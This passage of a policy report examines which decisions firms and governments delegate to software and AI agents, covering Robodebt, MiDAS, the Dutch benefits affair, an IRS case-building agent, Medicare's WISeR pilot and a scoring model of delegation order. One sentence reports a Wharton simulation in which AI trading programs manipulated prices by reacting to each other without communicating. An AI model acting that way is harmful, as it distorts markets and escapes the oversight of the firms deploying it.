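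Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further, requiring employers to assess and manage the risk of discrimination from high-risk systems. The state postponed the start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced the Act with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law relies mainly on notice, explanations of adverse decisions and a chance to ask for human review.

California has come closest to requiring that a person make dismissal decisions. In 2025 its legislature passed SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too broad. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, tried again in 2026 with SB 947, which as introduced would require a person to investigate independently before an employer acted on a system's output.

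### Dismissal by software

An employer knows far more about its staff than about applicants, and staff can object to its decisions. Colleagues will notice if someone is dismissed, and in Europe employees can usually challenge an unfair dismissal. American employers can dismiss most employees without a reason, so the law is a smaller obstacle there, but a dismissed worker is still much more likely to sue than a rejected applicant.

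Some employers have come close to delegating dismissal. In 2019 *The Verge*, a technology news site, published a letter in which Amazon's lawyer described how the company managed warehouse workers in Baltimore. A system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon said supervisors could override it. The system had delegated authority if terminations took effect before a supervisor considered them, but even if they didn't, it had a good deal of real authority.

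A 2025 survey by Resume Builder, a careers website, suggests this may be spreading to office work. Among American managers who used AI to manage their staff, 64% said they had used it in decisions about dismissals, and more than a fifth said they often let it make final decisions about staff without human input. Online surveys by companies seeking publicity are weak evidence, and "used it" could mean that a manager asked a chatbot to draft a letter.

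Platform workers, such as drivers and couriers who get jobs through an app, have faced automated dismissal for years. The platform "deactivates" their account, which stops them from working. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that Amazon was deactivating delivery drivers by automated email after software judged their performance, and that the drivers struggled to reach a person who could help. Amazon disputed the report. The software in these cases was simpler than today's AI agents, which could also investigate a complaint or hear a driver's explanation.

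In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of several drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the removals as automated decisions under the GDPR. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work goes further, requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law.

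### Rejections, offers and dismissals

Employers delegate rejections before offers mainly because rejections are far more common. At PSG, fewer than one application in ten led to an offer. An agent that handled only the unsuccessful applications would save most of the reviewing, and a person could still check every offer at little extra expense. An offer also commits the employer to paying a salary, so a bad offer directly harms the employer, while a bad rejection mostly harms the applicant.

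Agents will probably be allowed to make job offers first for jobs like the call centre jobs PSG fills. Its recruiters decide whether each applicant is above a certain standard, rather than looking for the single best candidate, and the demand for staff is so steady that they can usually place anyone who passes. An agent could make much of that decision from a test score and an interview score. A mistake also does limited harm, since many call centre workers leave within a year anyway. Luna, the agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, already chooses its own staff. Choosing a finance director is much harder to delegate, because there is only one position to fill and a bad choice may affect the employer for years.

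Employers will probably delegate job offers for ordinary employees to AI agents before they delegate dismissals. Someone who receives an offer has no reason to complain about how the employer made the decision, but a dismissed employee does, and can often name the manager responsible. Nobody has good figures on how often employers delegate either decision, so this prediction rests more on incentives than on evidence.

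Platform work shows that the order isn't fixed. Platforms automated the removal of workers long before most employers considered letting software make a job offer. Platforms generally treat their workers as contractors, who have little protection against dismissal, and their apps already record almost everything those workers do. Losing one driver among thousands costs a platform very little, but leaving a dangerous driver on the road for another day could cost it a great deal, so it has a reason to act before anyone investigates. Joining a platform is also largely automatic.

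How closely a worker is tied to the company may therefore predict delegation better than the type of decision does. Warehouse and call centre staff fall between drivers and office workers, since software measures their work closely and employers replace them often. Their managers are likely to keep signing dismissals, but an agent may well choose which workers' records the managers review.

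## Enforcement and benefits

Some governments, including the Dutch, let machines impose speeding fines decades before AI agents existed. A fine is an adverse decision by the state against a particular person, so any ranking that puts all such decisions last in the order of delegation is wrong about this case.

Speed enforcement was easy to automate because a camera measures the only fact in dispute, and the authorities can test the camera. The law also fixes the fine for each speed, so nobody has to weigh the driver's reasons. An officer usually had to stop the car to find out who was driving, until governments made the registered owner liable so that a number plate was enough to identify who owed the fine.

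The driver can also appeal. In *Öztürk v Germany* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may leave the punishment of minor traffic offences to administrative authorities, as long as the person can challenge the decision in a proper court. Appeals work fairly well for speeding because the notice states the time, place and speed, and the state can refund a mistaken fine in full.

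People are involved again when software has to interpret a picture. Since July 2021 Queensland has used AI cameras to look for drivers holding phones or not wearing seatbelts. A dark object in a driver's hand might be a phone or a wallet. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that in 2024 the AI made 208.4 million assessments and passed 2.7 million to human reviewers at an outside company. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports that the state's revenue office also reviewed cases before it issued about 114,000 fines.

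The AI therefore has delegated authority to clear drivers, which it does in almost 99% of assessments, but not to fine them. Only about 4% of the cases it passed to reviewers ended in a fine. Reviewers may have dropped some of the others for legal reasons, but if Queensland had fined everyone the AI flagged, it would probably have punished very many innocent drivers.

A camera programme can also issue fines efficiently without achieving much else. Similar cameras in the state of Victoria recorded 188,493 phone and seatbelt offences between July 2023 and September 2025, but the state's auditor-general could not tell how much the programme was contributing to road safety, according to the motoring site CarExpert.

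### Robodebt

Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands each had serious problems when they used software to pursue people for possible overpayments of public money, which they could not detect as reliably as a speed camera detects speeding.

Australian welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. Officials had long treated a mismatch between the two as a reason to investigate. The Robodebt scheme, which started in 2015, divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight. If this was higher than the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

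Suppose a student earns $26,000 in six months, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the next six. Her average over the year is $1,000 a fortnight. The software would count $1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight of her claim, although she had reported everything correctly. To clear herself, she might have to find payslips several years old.

The government had delegated the job of determining who owed it money, and 526,000 people received debt notices. Officials had a chance to stop the scheme before it started. The legal magazine LSJ reports that the Department of Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". A royal commission later found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was designing the scheme. In January 2015, Human Services did send its minister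 a brief noting that the law might need to be changed.

Appeals also failed to stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the government did not appeal to a higher level, where it might have lost more publicly.

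By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government persisted with it until November 2019 (APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator). The government therefore took about three years to correct the scheme after the public criticism, and five years after the legal advice. In 2020 it announced refunds of A$721 million.

Afterwards, staff had to find "additional proof" before they could conclude that someone owed money, according to The Conversation. The royal commission also recommended a body to monitor automated decisions across government (iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). Australia stopped letting computers decide who owed money, but its social security law still lets them make other decisions.

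### MiDAS

Michigan went further and automated findings of fraud, even though fraud requires intent, which no database records. The state's unemployment agency launched its MiDAS system in October 2013. When the system found a discrepancy between a claim and an employer's records, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

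MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud in its first two years. According to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, the state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. Robert Charette reported in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that, in a wider review, about 85% of the findings the computer made alone were wrong, as were 44% of those in which a person had some involvement. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but involving a person clearly didn't make the findings reliable.

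The agency's managers could have stopped MiDAS at any time, and the surge in fraud findings should have warned them. They also had a reason not to look closely. Charette reported that the agency's penalty fund grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. Claimants had a right to appeal, but many learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, after the appeal deadline had passed.

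The agency stopped making fraud findings without human review in 2015, about two years after the launch. Michigan's Supreme Court did not confirm until 2022 that victims could sue the state for damages, and the state then agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Dutch affair, software formally only triaged claims. The tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked their entitlement later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score claims for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model took into account whether an applicant was Dutch, and that officials received no explanation for high scores.

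The officials themselves then stopped payments, and often demanded all the money back over a small mistake such as a missing signature. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and many were left with debts of tens of thousands of euros. The model was only one cause. Officials found some of the worst-treated parents by investigating childminding agencies, without using the model, and the rule that a small mistake cost a parent the whole benefit came from a harsh reading of the law.

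Those officials had the formal authority to treat each family differently, so the affair is a warning against relying on a human decision-maker as the main protection. Others could have intervened too. In 2017 one of the authority's legal advisers concluded that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, and the national ombudsman criticised it publicly. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

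The tax authority stopped using the risk model in 2020, but computers still calculate and pay the benefits. The Netherlands has since created a public register of government algorithms and given its privacy regulator a role in coordinating their supervision.

### Who decides each kind of case now

All three governments stopped using software for the decision that had caused the scandal but kept it for most other work. Practice in other countries is similarly uneven. The table separates six kinds of decision that a single programme often combines.

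| Decision | What software typically does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Scores tax returns, claims or camera images | Software for the cases it passes over, and often a person for the cases it flags |
| Case-building | Summarises evidence and drafts documents | An official, who increasingly starts from the software's draft |
| Grant | Checks the rules and calculates the amount | Software for many routine benefits and tax refunds, but a caseworker for American food stamps |
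| Denial | Flags problems or recommends a refusal | Usually an official, or a clinician at a contractor |
| Fine | Measures or detects the offence | Software for speeding in some countries, a person where the evidence needs interpretation |
| Physical coercion | Suggests a suspect or target | A police officer, judge or military commander |

### An agent that builds fraud cases

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already uses AI for triage. According to the personal finance site Money, a tool trained on past audits gives each tax return a risk score, and a person reviews the result before the agency decides whether to audit. The reviewer can throw out a bad lead but is unlikely to see the dishonest returns that scored low. Triage can also be unfair. *AI in Government & what happens without explainability* (Harris, 2025) cites an internal British assessment which found that a system for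 recommending whom to investigate for benefit fraud wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others.

In November 2026, IRS official Jim Clifford described a pilot of an AI agent for possible fraud and identity theft cases, which Bracken (2026) reported in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*. Existing models would still flag the returns, and the agent would organise the letters between the agency and the taxpayer. When the taxpayer replies, Clifford wants the agent to "review the response, summarize it, build a case" and then hand the case to an employee. He gave no date for wider use and said that a person would always make the judgements.

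On this description the agent will have no delegated authority over a finding of fraud, but its real authority will depend on what the employee reads. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”*, a research note by Kerry Thornhill, gives the example of a woman who answers an identity check with a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The agent's summary reads "address documents provided", and an employee with a long queue keeps her return on hold. Thornhill points out that Clifford's account leaves open whether employees will see the original pages and whether the IRS will keep the summaries. Without both, the woman could not find out that her employer's letter had made no difference because nobody had read it.

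Employees will have less time to read the originals. The IRS workforce fell from 100,000 to about 75,000 in 2025, according to Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025). The agency hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount has barely changed, and its chief is promoting an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, 2026). As in Aghion and Tirole's model, this kind of overload can transfer real authority to an agent even if nobody changes its permissions.

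AI already prepares other parts of an IRS case. Tax examiners can use it to draft audit reports and requests for documents, which they then review and finish (PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*). Axios reports that the agency planned to use AI agents to search and summarise cases in its appeals office and in the service that helps taxpayers in difficulty. A taxpayer who challenges a decision based on one AI summary could therefore have her appeal judged using another AI summary. The second summary might correct errors in the first, but only if it is based on the original letters.

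There is still a good case for the pilot. Bracken cites an estimate by GAO, the federal auditor, that tax fraud costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year. Honest people whose returns the IRS has flagged by mistake also benefit if their letters are read promptly.

The IRS's oversight of its AI has fallen behind, however. GAO (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the agency in the summer of 2025. In its full report, GAO found that the agency's inventory left out several tools that officials said it had contracted for to help build criminal cases, so an auditor who relies on the inventory would not know to check them. GAO also found that the agency had no plan to fill gaps in its staff's AI skills. A later report found that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some uses (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

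### Medicare pays companies to find savings

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get permission before they treat someone. A pilot called WISeR changed this in six states in January 2026. It covers treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient and face a review before Medicare pays.

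Private companies use AI to help carry out these reviews. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that Medicare's payment contractors then pay or deny claims according to the companies' decisions. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, GAO concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over these claims to the companies.

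It is less clear how much authority passes to the software. A clinician must review every denial, so the AI should not be able to refuse a claim alone. But the clinician works for a company that earns a share of the money Medicare doesn't spend. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that little is known about the AI systems. It sued for records of the pilot and published about 1,000 pages in September 2026.

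The records include two safeguards against unjustified denials. A company loses its payment for a denial that a patient overturns on appeal, and it earns less if its reviews are slow or inaccurate. Both seem weak. A low quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%. If patients appeal a share *a* of wrongful denials and win a share *w* of those appeals, the company still gets paid for

1 − *a* × *w*

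of them. At the 2023 rates for private Medicare Advantage plans (about 12% and 80%), a WISeR company would keep its payment for about 90% of its wrongful denials. Patients may appeal more often when a denial is clearly wrong, but nearly all of them would have to do so before the threat of losing payment removed most of the incentive.

Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. A high denial rate does not prove that the decisions were bad, because Medicare chose treatments that it suspected doctors were overusing. But Hanson describes letters from February and March in which Medicare confronted four of the six companies, including a letter to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". Cohen and Guariglia (2026) published these letters among more than 800 further pages in *New Records Obtained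 by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

Delay has caused some of the clearest problems. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although companies were supposed to answer within three. In Washington state, 16 hospitals told their association that patients who used to get a procedure in about two weeks were now waiting four to eight weeks for the approval alone. Delayed approvals don't appear in denial statistics, even though patients go without treatment while they wait.

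Another company, Innovaccer, warned Medicare a month before the launch that its software was not ready, and said it would approve every request automatically until it was. Medicare could tolerate this for a while because the result was some unnecessary treatment, but it could hardly have let a company automatically deny every request. Software can get authority over approvals much sooner than over denials because only denials need a clinician's signature.

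The pilot seems to be reducing treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in JAMA. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by about 15% in the pilot states relative to other states, and the other targeted treatments fell by about 20%. Use of treatments the pilot doesn't target did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the programme reduces use of the treatments it targets, but the data don't show whether patients needed the treatments they missed. Part of the fall might also come from doctors who no longer bother to request approval.

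Congress has not repealed the pilot. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a proposal to do so. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to end it.

### Food stamps and the 6% threshold

States that run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps) have an even stronger financial reason to look for errors. The federal government used to pay the whole cost of the benefits. Under a 2025 law, most states whose payment error rate is 6% or higher will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost, depending on the rate. The national rate in 2025 was 10.62%. Blake cites an analysis by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, that found 35 states would have to pay part of the cost if their rates stayed the same.

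The amount a state owes rises in steps with its error rate. A state that pays out $1 billion a year in food stamps would owe nothing at 5.9%, $50 million at 6%, and $150 million at 10% or more. The software costs far less. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system that scores cases by their risk of error, West Virginia spent nearly $900,000 on the same product, and Florida's legislature approved $4 million for a similar purpose.

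The error rate counts families who received too much or too little, but not eligible families whom the state wrongly refused, so a caseworker can avoid raising it by refusing doubtful applications. A state could therefore reach 5.9% partly by turning away people who qualify. A system that flags doubtful cases, even accurately, gives caseworkers more reasons to refuse.

The incentive varies by state. CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, by a think tank that opposes the change, notes that Congress gave states with very high error rates up to two more years before they must pay. A state with an error rate just below that threshold therefore has more reason to hurry than one above it.

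Michigan, one of the states already using AI, has a system called MiCARA that checks SNAP applications for inconsistencies before a caseworker approves them. The state wanted to review more cases than its staff could manage (States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026)). In three months, MiCARA carried out 17,500 reviews and found $150,000 in potential errors, or about $9 per review. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags correct applications, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reviews were worth the delay and worry they may have caused.

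Nevada's system helped staff identify about $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months, according to its vendor. At that rate, the overpayments found would equal the system's price in about eight months. Nevada reports that the system has caused no wrongful denials or delays. The state may be right, but wrongful denials are hard to find unless someone reviews refused applications as carefully as approved ones.

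Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say their systems help caseworkers, who still make every decision. After its experience with MiDAS, Michigan is probably unwilling to describe its system any other way. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked the state for evidence that MiCARA works, especially on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English (Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026)). Advocates elsewhere also see little evidence of safeguards (Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026)), and Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes the systems as untested.

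Checking before payment lets a family correct a mistake on a form before it turns into a debt, which is an advantage over Robodebt and MiDAS. A sensible state would also use the software to find underpayments, and would measure how many eligible families it refuses, though the new law does not reward it for measuring this.

### Do people cheat more when a machine checks them?

Enforcement also has to deter people. If taxpayers think an AI auditor is easier to fool than a human one, an agency could lose more to new cheating than it saves on staff. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) tested this with 170 students at a German university.

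Each student secretly drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number. One winner per session would receive €15 times the number reported, so a student who drew a 2 could claim €90 instead of €30 by reporting a 6. The researchers could detect lies because nearly all the cards were 2s.

The winner then faced a check by either the experimenter or a computer program. Higher reports were more likely to lead to a check, and larger lies were more likely to lead to a penalty. For a student who drew *a* and reported *r*, the chance of a penalty was

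(*r* / 10) × (*r* − *a*) / *r* = (*r* − *a*) / 10

A student who drew a 2 and reported a 6 therefore had a 40% chance of a penalty, which cut the prize from €90 to €15. The expected prize was 0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15 = €60, twice the reward for honesty. Both auditors used the same odds, but only half of the groups knew the odds.

| Auditor and rules | Honest | Lied a little | Reported a 6 falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
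| Human, rules disclosed | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Machine, rules disclosed | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Human, rules secret | 61% | 19% | 21% |
| Machine, rules secret | 42% | 11% | 47% |

When students knew the rules, it made almost no difference whether a human or a machine checked them. When the rules were secret, 47% of those checked by the machine told the biggest possible lie, compared with 21% of those checked by the human. The share of students who lied at all did not differ significantly between the groups, so the machine seems to have increased the size of lies more than their frequency.

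Tax authorities keep their selection methods secret so that people can't work around them, but the experiment suggests that secrecy might encourage some people to take bigger risks against a machine. I would be cautious about applying this result to real taxpayers.

The groups had only 38 to 48 students each, nobody's savings were at stake, and taxpayers often don't know whether a person or a machine will look at their return. A tax office could still publish the general rules for penalties while keeping its audit triggers secret.

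### Arrest and military force

Police forces generally use AI to suggest whom to arrest and leave the arrest to an officer. Harris cites a *Washington Post* investigation from January 2025 which found that American police had wrongfully arrested at least eight people after facial recognition software identified them. One of them, Christopher Gatlin, needed more than two years to clear his name. Police policy in his case called such matches "nonscientific" and did not allow officers to rely on them alone, and the officers had full formal authority to ignore the match. An appeal can't fully undo the harm of a wrongful arrest, though we can't tell from eight known cases how often these arrests happen.

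Military targeting is the extreme case, because a mistake can kill people and commanders may have very little time. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a human makes the final decision. A thousand strikes a day is one every 86 seconds. This doesn't show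 how long anyone spent on the school, since many officers can work at once on targets prepared earlier, but it does suggest that urgency can shift real authority to software even when lethal force is formally the last thing to be delegated. Missile defence is an exception to that formal order. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, because a crew may have only seconds and radar can measure a missile's speed and course, whereas no such measurement can identify a school that an old database lists as a military building.

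## A forecast of the order

The factors that affect which decisions an organisation will delegate first can conflict. Issuing a speeding fine needs almost no judgement but the driver may resent it, while deciding which job applications to leave unread needs more judgement but hardly anyone complains about it. A simple way to weigh these factors is to score each decision from 0 to 2 on five criteria and add up the scores.

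### Scoring twelve decisions

- **Codifiability.** A decision scores 2 if written rules settle nearly every case, 1 if they settle many, and 0 if experienced people often disagree about the right answer.
- **Cheap and reversible error.** It scores 2 if a mistake costs the organisation little or the organisation can undo most of the loss, and 0 if a mistake could be very expensive or permanent.
- **Low expected blame.** It scores 2 if people rarely notice a mistake, and 0 if they could easily trace a serious one to a named manager or official.
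- **Acceptance.** It scores 2 if the people affected have little reason to care who decides, and 0 if they are likely to object strongly.
- **Legal freedom.** It scores 2 if the law rarely requires a person to decide, 1 if it sets conditions or allows automation only in some countries, and 0 if it nearly always reserves the decision for a person.

The error score counts only the organisation's own losses, because the organisation chooses whether to delegate. An applicant's or claimant's loss affects the forecast only if it leads to blame, resistance or legal trouble. The scores are this report's own judgements, based on the evidence about each force, not measurements.

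| Decision | Codifiable | Cheap error | Low blame | Accepted | Legal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms** | | | | | | |
| Pay an ordinary invoice that matches its order | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Make a small capped purchase | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Leave a job application unread | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Reject an applicant at first screening | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Offer someone an entry-level job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
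| Award a large contract | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Dismiss an employee | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Governments** | | | | | | |
| Choose which tax returns to audit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Grant a routine benefit | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Issue a speeding fine from a camera | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Make a small capped purchase | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Stop a benefit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
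| Arrest someone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company's small, capped purchase gets 1 for codifiability, because choosing a product takes some judgement, and 2 for each of the other four criteria, for a total of 9. The card's limit caps the loss, a few wasted dollars rarely get anyone into trouble, sellers don't mind who pays them, and contract law doesn't require a person. The same purchase gets 7 in government, where officials answer for public money and procurement rules limit who can spend it.

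Stopping a benefit scores 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 3. Rules define who qualifies, but the agency has to judge whether a claimant's circumstances have really changed. If it gets this wrong, it may have to handle an appeal and repay the money. The claimant has a strong reason to object and is easy for a journalist to find. In Europe, the agency generally needs a specific law before it can automate the decision.

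A one-point gap means little, because changing one score would close it. Reading the table as three groups is safer: decisions that score 7 or more, which organisations will delegate first; those that score 5 or 6; and those that score 3 or less. Adding up the scores also understates the effect of the law, because high scores on other factors can't offset a legal requirement that a person make the decision.

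MIT CISR's matrix of ambiguity and risk roughly covers the first two columns. On those columns alone, granting a benefit is only one point ahead of stopping one. Adding blame, acceptance and the law widens the gap to five points.

### How well the order fits current practice

Organisations have already delegated six of the seven highest-scoring decisions to software somewhere, though not always to AI agents. The exception is the small government purchase. People still formally make most of the decisions that score 3 or less. Anyone who scores these decisions today already knows which ones organisations have automated, so the agreement between the scores and current practice is weaker evidence than it looks, and the cases that don't fit are more informative.

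Payments are the most awkward case, because paying a matching invoice gets the highest score in the table but few British financial firms plan to let AI agents make payments. The best evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of these 105 had deployed agents and 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, but only 2% had broadly autonomous ones. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the next year, for sensitive activities such as initiating payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers.

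This is partly because banks mostly move other people's money, which carries more blame and legal risk than paying their own bills. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the FCA will use its existing rules to hold senior managers responsible for wrongdoing that involves agents.

Ordinary software also pays matching invoices already, so an AI agent adds little there. The decisions people gave up first are therefore not always the ones AI agents will take over first. Agents are most useful where fixed rules are not enough but mistakes still do little harm. Small purchases and triage fit this better than paying matching invoices does.

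Securities trading also fits the table poorly. Simple programs have traded for decades, but JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. A single small trade would score well, because its cost is limited and the law rarely requires a person to approve it. But the table scores one decision at a time, so it misses the danger that comes from many trades at once. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by researchers at the Wharton business school in which AI programs manipulated prices without communicating, by reacting to one another's trades.

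It also leaves out how much an organisation saves. The governments behind Robodebt and MiDAS expected to recover a lot of money from many people, so they automated decisions that would score about as low as stopping a benefit. A large enough saving can outweigh a low score, at least until the mistakes become public.

Removing a driver from a platform is a different decision from dismissing an employee, so platforms that remove drivers automatically are not an exception to this order. Removing a driver would score about 5 (1 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1), because a platform is less closely tied to its drivers than an employer is to its staff. In the EU, the new platform work directive should reduce the legal score to 0.

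Law enforcement seems to be an early use of AI in American government inventories. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than a year earlier. Law enforcement made up 54% of the uses at the Department of Justice and 36% at the Department of Homeland Security. It made up about 62% of the Justice Department's deployed uses, while most of the department's pilots were for administration and IT (MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025*).

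These inventories fit a forecast that agents will help to choose and prepare enforcement cases long before they impose penalties. But they are weak evidence for it, because they count uses of AI without recording who makes the final decision. A tool that helps the FBI triage threats counts as one use, and so would a system that ordered arrests. Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact. One of these, at Veterans Affairs, has "Automated Enforcement" in its name (GovExec (2026)), but it is a network security tool and presumably acts against suspicious devices rather than people.

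### Changing the weights

The five forces may not be equally important, so the next table shows each total when blame or cost counts double. The last column weights the forces equally but includes losses to applicants, employees and claimants in the error score.

| Decision | Equal weights | Blame doubled | Cost doubled | Outsiders' losses included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms** | | | | |
| Pay a matching invoice | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
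| Small capped purchase | 9 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Leave an application unread | 7 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Reject an applicant | 6 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Offer an entry-level job | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Award a large contract | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dismiss an employee | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Governments** | | | | |
| Choose returns to audit | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Grant a routine benefit | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Speeding fine | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
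| Small capped purchase | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Stop a benefit | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Arrest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the weight on blame doesn't change either order, but it puts audit selection and benefit grants further ahead of fines. Doubling the weight on cost makes the top four government decisions tie, which strengthens the case for automating fines that the state can easily refund. Large contracts also tie with dismissals, because a bad contract can cost a firm far more than a wrongful dismissal.

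Counting outsiders' losses changes the order more. Entry-level offers move ahead of rejections and tie with leaving applications unread. If firms had to bear the applicant's loss, they would have good reason to delegate offers first.

### Rival explanations

A simpler theory is that capability alone sets the order, so agents get each decision as soon as they can make it well. This explains some of the timing, since employers could not delegate job interviews to software until voice AI could conduct them. Capability also overlaps with codifiability. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a global survey of financial firms that links higher autonomy to "well-defined, repeatable tasks".

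Decisions that need the same skill don't always pass to agents together, and blame, law and cost explain this better than capability does. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, software can approve a treatment request but a clinician must review every refusal, although both decisions depend on the same medical question. Employers have automated many more rejections than offers, although an agent that can tell when a call centre applicant falls below the required standard can also tell when one meets it.

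Staff shortages are another explanation, especially in government. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources (Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He still wanted agents to have minimal privileges and the department to monitor its networks continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event and supported keeping people involved.

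Staff shortages seem to explain when an agency delegates better than they explain what it delegates first. If shortages set the order, the agencies with the deepest cuts should delegate first, starting with the decisions that take the most staff time. The Internal Revenue Service partly fits this pattern. It is testing its case-building agent after deep staff cuts, but its employees still judge each case, even though that also takes time.

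Job cuts can also slow delegation, because an agency with too few people to check cases may also have too few to set up an agent properly. Brookings found that since the start of 2025 the government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. It also suggested that linking AI to job cuts may make staff more reluctant to adopt it.

Competition gives firms a reason to hurry that tax offices don't have. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators, and found that 57% of fintechs (newer, technology-based financial firms) were adopting AI agents, compared with 45% of traditional financial institutions. Fintechs were also ahead in AI customer support, by 82% to 67%. Competition may explain part of these gaps, but fintechs also have fewer old computer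 systems to work around.

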